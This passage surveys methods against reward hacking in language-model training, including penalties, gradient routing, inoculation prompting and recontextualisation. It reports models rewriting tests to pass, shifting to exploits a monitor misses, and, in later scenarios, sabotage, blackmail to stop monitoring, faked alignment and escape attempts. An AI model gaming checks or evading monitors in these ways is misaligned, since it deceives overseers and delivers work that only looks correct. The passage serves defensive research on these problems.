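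The formula also covers exploits that earn as much as correct answers. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference policy. This prevents exploits from displacing correct answers, as they did in the experiments by Moya and colleagues, but it also prevents correct answers from displacing exploits. In one case in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training happened to suppress hacking, and raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

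KL penalties have had mixed results in experiments with language models. In the repair experiment by Lu and colleagues, a KL penalty barely reduced hacking on new tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of a weak AI judge with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the model hacked in much the same way at every weight. But *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies with a KL penalty did much better than policies without one when the reward came from a model trained on people's choices. Such a reward model tends to overrate responses unlike those it was trained on. A KL penalty discourages those responses if the reference policy rarely gives them.

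In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out that a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. They propose limiting the steepness of the reward around the policy instead. They argue that if a small change to the model's parameters makes the reward collapse, the high reward probably comes from a scoring error. They subtract a multiple of the squared gradient, which measures this steepness, so training favours policies whose reward stays high under small changes. This did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, and in one it stopped a small model from hacking the AI judge that graded its mathematics.

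The theory assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have, and it covers only exploits that depend on steep peaks in the reward. If a model rewrites a test to accept anything, that exploit might not depend on a steep peak, because the test keeps passing however the model varies the rest of its answer.

### Comparing where policies end up

The usual KL penalty compares the trained policy's choices with the reference policy's in each situation, so it can miss small changes that add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in a simulation where a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes and the reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

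Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, which grows much faster when a policy does something the reference policy almost never does. Suppose the cleaning robot recycles dirt on half its days. If the reference policy recycled on one day in 1,000, the KL divergence is 2.8 and the χ² divergence is 249. If it recycled on one day in 10,000, they rise to 3.9 and 2,499.

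With this measure they can prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the reward and the intended objective across everything the reference policy does. If the trained policy does only things that the reference policy sometimes does, and gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain in reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

For example, if r is 0.9 and the reward has risen by one standard deviation, the intended objective must also have improved as long as χ² is below 5.3, but above that the formula gives no guarantee. Training therefore maximises the reward minus a multiple of √χ². That multiple can be smaller when the reward tracks the objective more closely under the reference policy.

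Nobody can directly calculate the divergence between occupancy measures in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the situations that the two policies reach. They then subtract reward according to the network's score for how unusual a situation is. This is also a deduction, but it depends on unfamiliarity rather than suspected cheating.

They tested it in five environments. In one, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table gives the median score on the intended objective over five seeds. Higher is better, and each column with a limit uses the weight that worked best.

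| Environment | No limit | Reference policy | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
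| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a limit, every policy ended up worse than the one it started from. The χ² limit prevented this in every case and clearly beat the usual KL penalty in glucose control and tomato watering. For a language model that gives a single response, comparing occupancy is the same as comparing actions, so the two methods differ only in their choice of divergence, and their results are close.

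In the pandemic simulation, even the best limit recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. The limit keeps the policy near the reference policy, which was far from the best one. Designers would also have to choose the limit's weight without the true scores, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² limit worked over a wider range of weights.

### Limiting changes in how the model processes the prompt

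A language model assigns probabilities to each next word in the prompt as well as in its own answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* introduced prompt KL regularisation at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. This method penalises changes in the model's predictions on the prompt, but not changes in its answers.

On three tasks of different sizes, this method kept hacking below 3%, while standard training produced hacking rates of up to 100%. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to hack partly by representing the task differently. Two further experiments support this explanation. Changing the model's internal activations while it processed the prompt reduced hacking with less loss of accuracy than changing them while it wrote the answer. Copying prompt activations from one trained model to another could transfer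 or reduce hacking.

If that explanation holds, the limit avoids the main drawback of an ordinary KL penalty, which is that it restricts honest answers as well as exploits. But the limit does not penalize an exploit that a model can learn without changing how it processes the prompt.

### Confining what the model learns from an exploit

Gradient routing uses a monitor, but to decide which parts of the model learn from an attempt and not what the attempt earns. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted it to language models with a method called GRAFT:

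1. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of parameters, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on, and every attempt keeps its full reward.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, training updates both sets. If it does, training updates only the forget set, at double strength, so that flagged exploits are reinforced about as strongly in total as before.
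4. The model also practises on separate "anchor" tasks with only the retain set switched on, so that it learns to work without the forget set.
5. After training, they delete the forget set.

Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with a penalty on the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, using Qwen3-8B. Their monitor caught every attempt that replaced the test with one that accepts anything. It missed attempts that substituted an easier puzzle or removed only the rule about using each number once.

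The penalty eliminated the exploit that the monitor caught, but the model then removed the rule about the numbers in about 26% of its attempts. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. This is clear evidence that the penalty displaced the hacking to another exploit, and developers who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, it hacked in 1.6% of attempts, counting every kind of exploit, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Its solve rate on puzzles without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start, a gain similar to that of the best alternatives. Adding the two sets of parameters without routing the updates left hacking at about 22%, so the lower rate depended on the routing.

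GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, which helps explain why the missed exploits never became dominant. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts replace the test and are flagged, while one removes the rule about the numbers and is missed. If the 15 are penalized, the missed exploit's reward is 3.87 standard deviations above the group's average, and training reinforces it strongly. GRAFT keeps the full reward for all 16 but calculates the average only from unflagged attempts. The missed exploit is the only unflagged attempt, so its reward equals the average and training doesn't reinforce it. If the group also contains unflagged failures, the missed exploit scores above average and updates both sets. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget set may absorb part of what the model learns from it, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

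A much smaller model showed the same pattern. It earned a reward of 1 for answering a question such as what colour a banana is, and 0.1 for using each of four words, including "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently, while GRAFT prevented both the detected and undetected forms of hacking. Ward and colleagues also applied a penalty on the anchor tasks in the six small environments they built, so those results support combining GRAFT with a penalty.

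### When routing failed and a penalty did better

GRAFT did worse in one version of a sorting task. The model had to put a list of numbers in order, but on half the prompts it could earn reward by copying the list unchanged. In the original version, the other half of the prompts included an instruction about the format of the answer, so the model could tell the two halves apart and learned to sort when it saw the instruction. The researchers then removed that instruction, so the two halves differed only subtly in the order of the numbers.

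The model now copied the list on every prompt, including those where copying earned nothing extra. It produced no sorted lists, so training had no correct behaviour to reinforce in either set of parameters. Deleting the forget set therefore removed the exploit but left the model unable to sort. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

The cleaning robot could fail in the same way. If it recycles dirt every day, routing may isolate that habit, but the robot will have no examples of proper cleaning to learn from. Ward and colleagues note that a good enough monitor would solve the problem by removing all reward for the exploit.

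GRAFT also depends on flagged and unflagged exploits having enough in common. In an addition task, Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor caught with those it missed, and the model ended up hacking about 60% of the time. They also deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often routing would beat a penalty in ordinary training. None of their reinforcement learning experiments used a language model as the monitor, as many developers would.

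### Changing the instructions in training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the exploit to the training prompts and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that learned by imitating examples. In one experiment, every example solution was a hack that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. The researchers added an instruction to each problem, such as a request for code that would pass the visible test but give wrong results on any other input. When tested without the instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts.

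When an example already fits its instructions, the model learns less from it about how to behave without them. In reinforcement learning, though, the instruction also makes the model produce more exploits. To avoid this, Wichers and colleagues propose collecting attempts with the ordinary prompt and adding the instruction only when updating the policy. Azarbal and colleagues tested this version later in 2025 and called it recontextualisation.

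Suppose a policy chooses between an exploit and an honest attempt, and uses the exploit 5% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when the prompt tells it to. Each time training reinforces the exploit, the policy's preference for it increases in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the exploit's probability under the prompt used for the update. The last column shows this increase multiplied by how often the exploit occurs, assuming that training rewards each occurrence equally.

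| Method | How often the exploit occurs | Push from each occurrence | Total push |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| Inoculation prompting | 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Recontextualisation | 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 |

In the last two rows, the push towards cheating affects how the model behaves when it is told to cheat, and only part of that effect may carry over to ordinary prompts. Inoculation prompting therefore works only if little carries over, whereas recontextualisation also makes the push smaller.

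The exact wording of the instruction matters. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples in which it agreed with users who were always right, and it learned to agree with wrong users too. An instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution is correct reduced this habit, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best, so designers can test candidates in advance.

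In reinforcement learning, how well inoculation works depends on whether the model still practises the intended task. In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated hacking, but the model's puzzle-solving only partly recovered. In Ward and colleagues' version, it reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and it improved puzzle-solving less than GRAFT did. When they closed the loopholes on half the prompts and told the model so, inoculation worked as well as GRAFT on both measures, without needing a monitor during training.

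### Keeping hacking from spreading

Some of these methods aim to limit what else a model learns from hacking, even if the hacking continues. In the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in programming environments with loopholes. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Of the remedies MacDiarmid and colleagues tested, inoculation prompting prevented this other misbehavior most reliably. The instructions presented hacking as acceptable, and the models still hacked but didn't become more harmful in other ways.

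Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The instructions hinted at the available exploits, and models that learned to hack did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training. The researchers then tested the models in other scenarios, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Models that had learned to hack behaved much worse than before. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also hacked, but they scored about the same in these scenarios as models that had never learned to hack.

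Models trained in a version without loopholes didn't become more harmful either, so a penalty that prevents hacking should also prevent this. A penalty might not help if it only moves the model to an undetected exploit, because the model would still be learning to hack.

Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Jose and Stastny also tried, without success, to replace the instruction by first training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then approved of hacking when asked, but after learning to hack it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

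The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic ran another experiment in August 2026, in which it trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain login credentials. Anthropic designed the experiment to study such behaviour under controlled conditions, so the results don't show how often ordinary training leads to it.

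### If the exploit still earns reward

A weakness of these methods is that the exploit still earns its full reward. A KL penalty may only slow the exploit's spread. If developers delete the forget set and then resume ordinary training with the same loopholes, the model can learn the exploit again. A model trained with an inoculation prompt has practised the exploit and may use it whenever its input resembles that prompt.

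Models trained to imitate harmful examples provide evidence for this last concern. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to act as a malicious assistant. The resulting models misbehaved again under several other instructions, including a harmless one that didn't cause misbehaviour in the original model or in a model trained on secure code. Inoculation made the misbehaviour depend on the context but didn't remove it.

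*When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu, 2026) describes an exploit that first fails, then recedes and later returns during training. Wu's remedy works much like a penalty: before training updates the policy, it reduces the credit for attempts that show internal signs of hacking. This suppressed hacking more robustly than adjusting the model's activations while it generated answers, which is a point in favour of making the exploit less rewarding.

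One reply is that an exploit's reward affects the model only during training, so it stops mattering if designers remove the habit before release and then stop training. Ward and colleagues tested how thoroughly GRAFT removes such a habit. They trained Qwen3-32B to imitate coding agents, half of which had cheated, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating. When they told the finished model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of them. This was a single training run without reinforcement learning, but it suggests that deleting parameters can remove an exploit more completely than removing an instruction does.

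Designers can add a training step to inoculation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests one in which the model first answers without the inoculation prompt, then learns to give the same answers with the prompt restored. It also checks the result with paraphrases of the prompt, since designers can't anticipate every phrase that might bring the behaviour back.

Unlike a penalty, leaving the reward alone also gives the model nothing to gain by hiding an exploit from the monitor. In Ward and colleagues' small environments, models trained with GRAFT never learned which exploits the monitor could detect, while models trained with a penalty used the undetected ones almost exclusively. Ward and colleagues suggest that designers with more than one monitor combine the methods, using some monitors to adjust the reward and others to route the updates.
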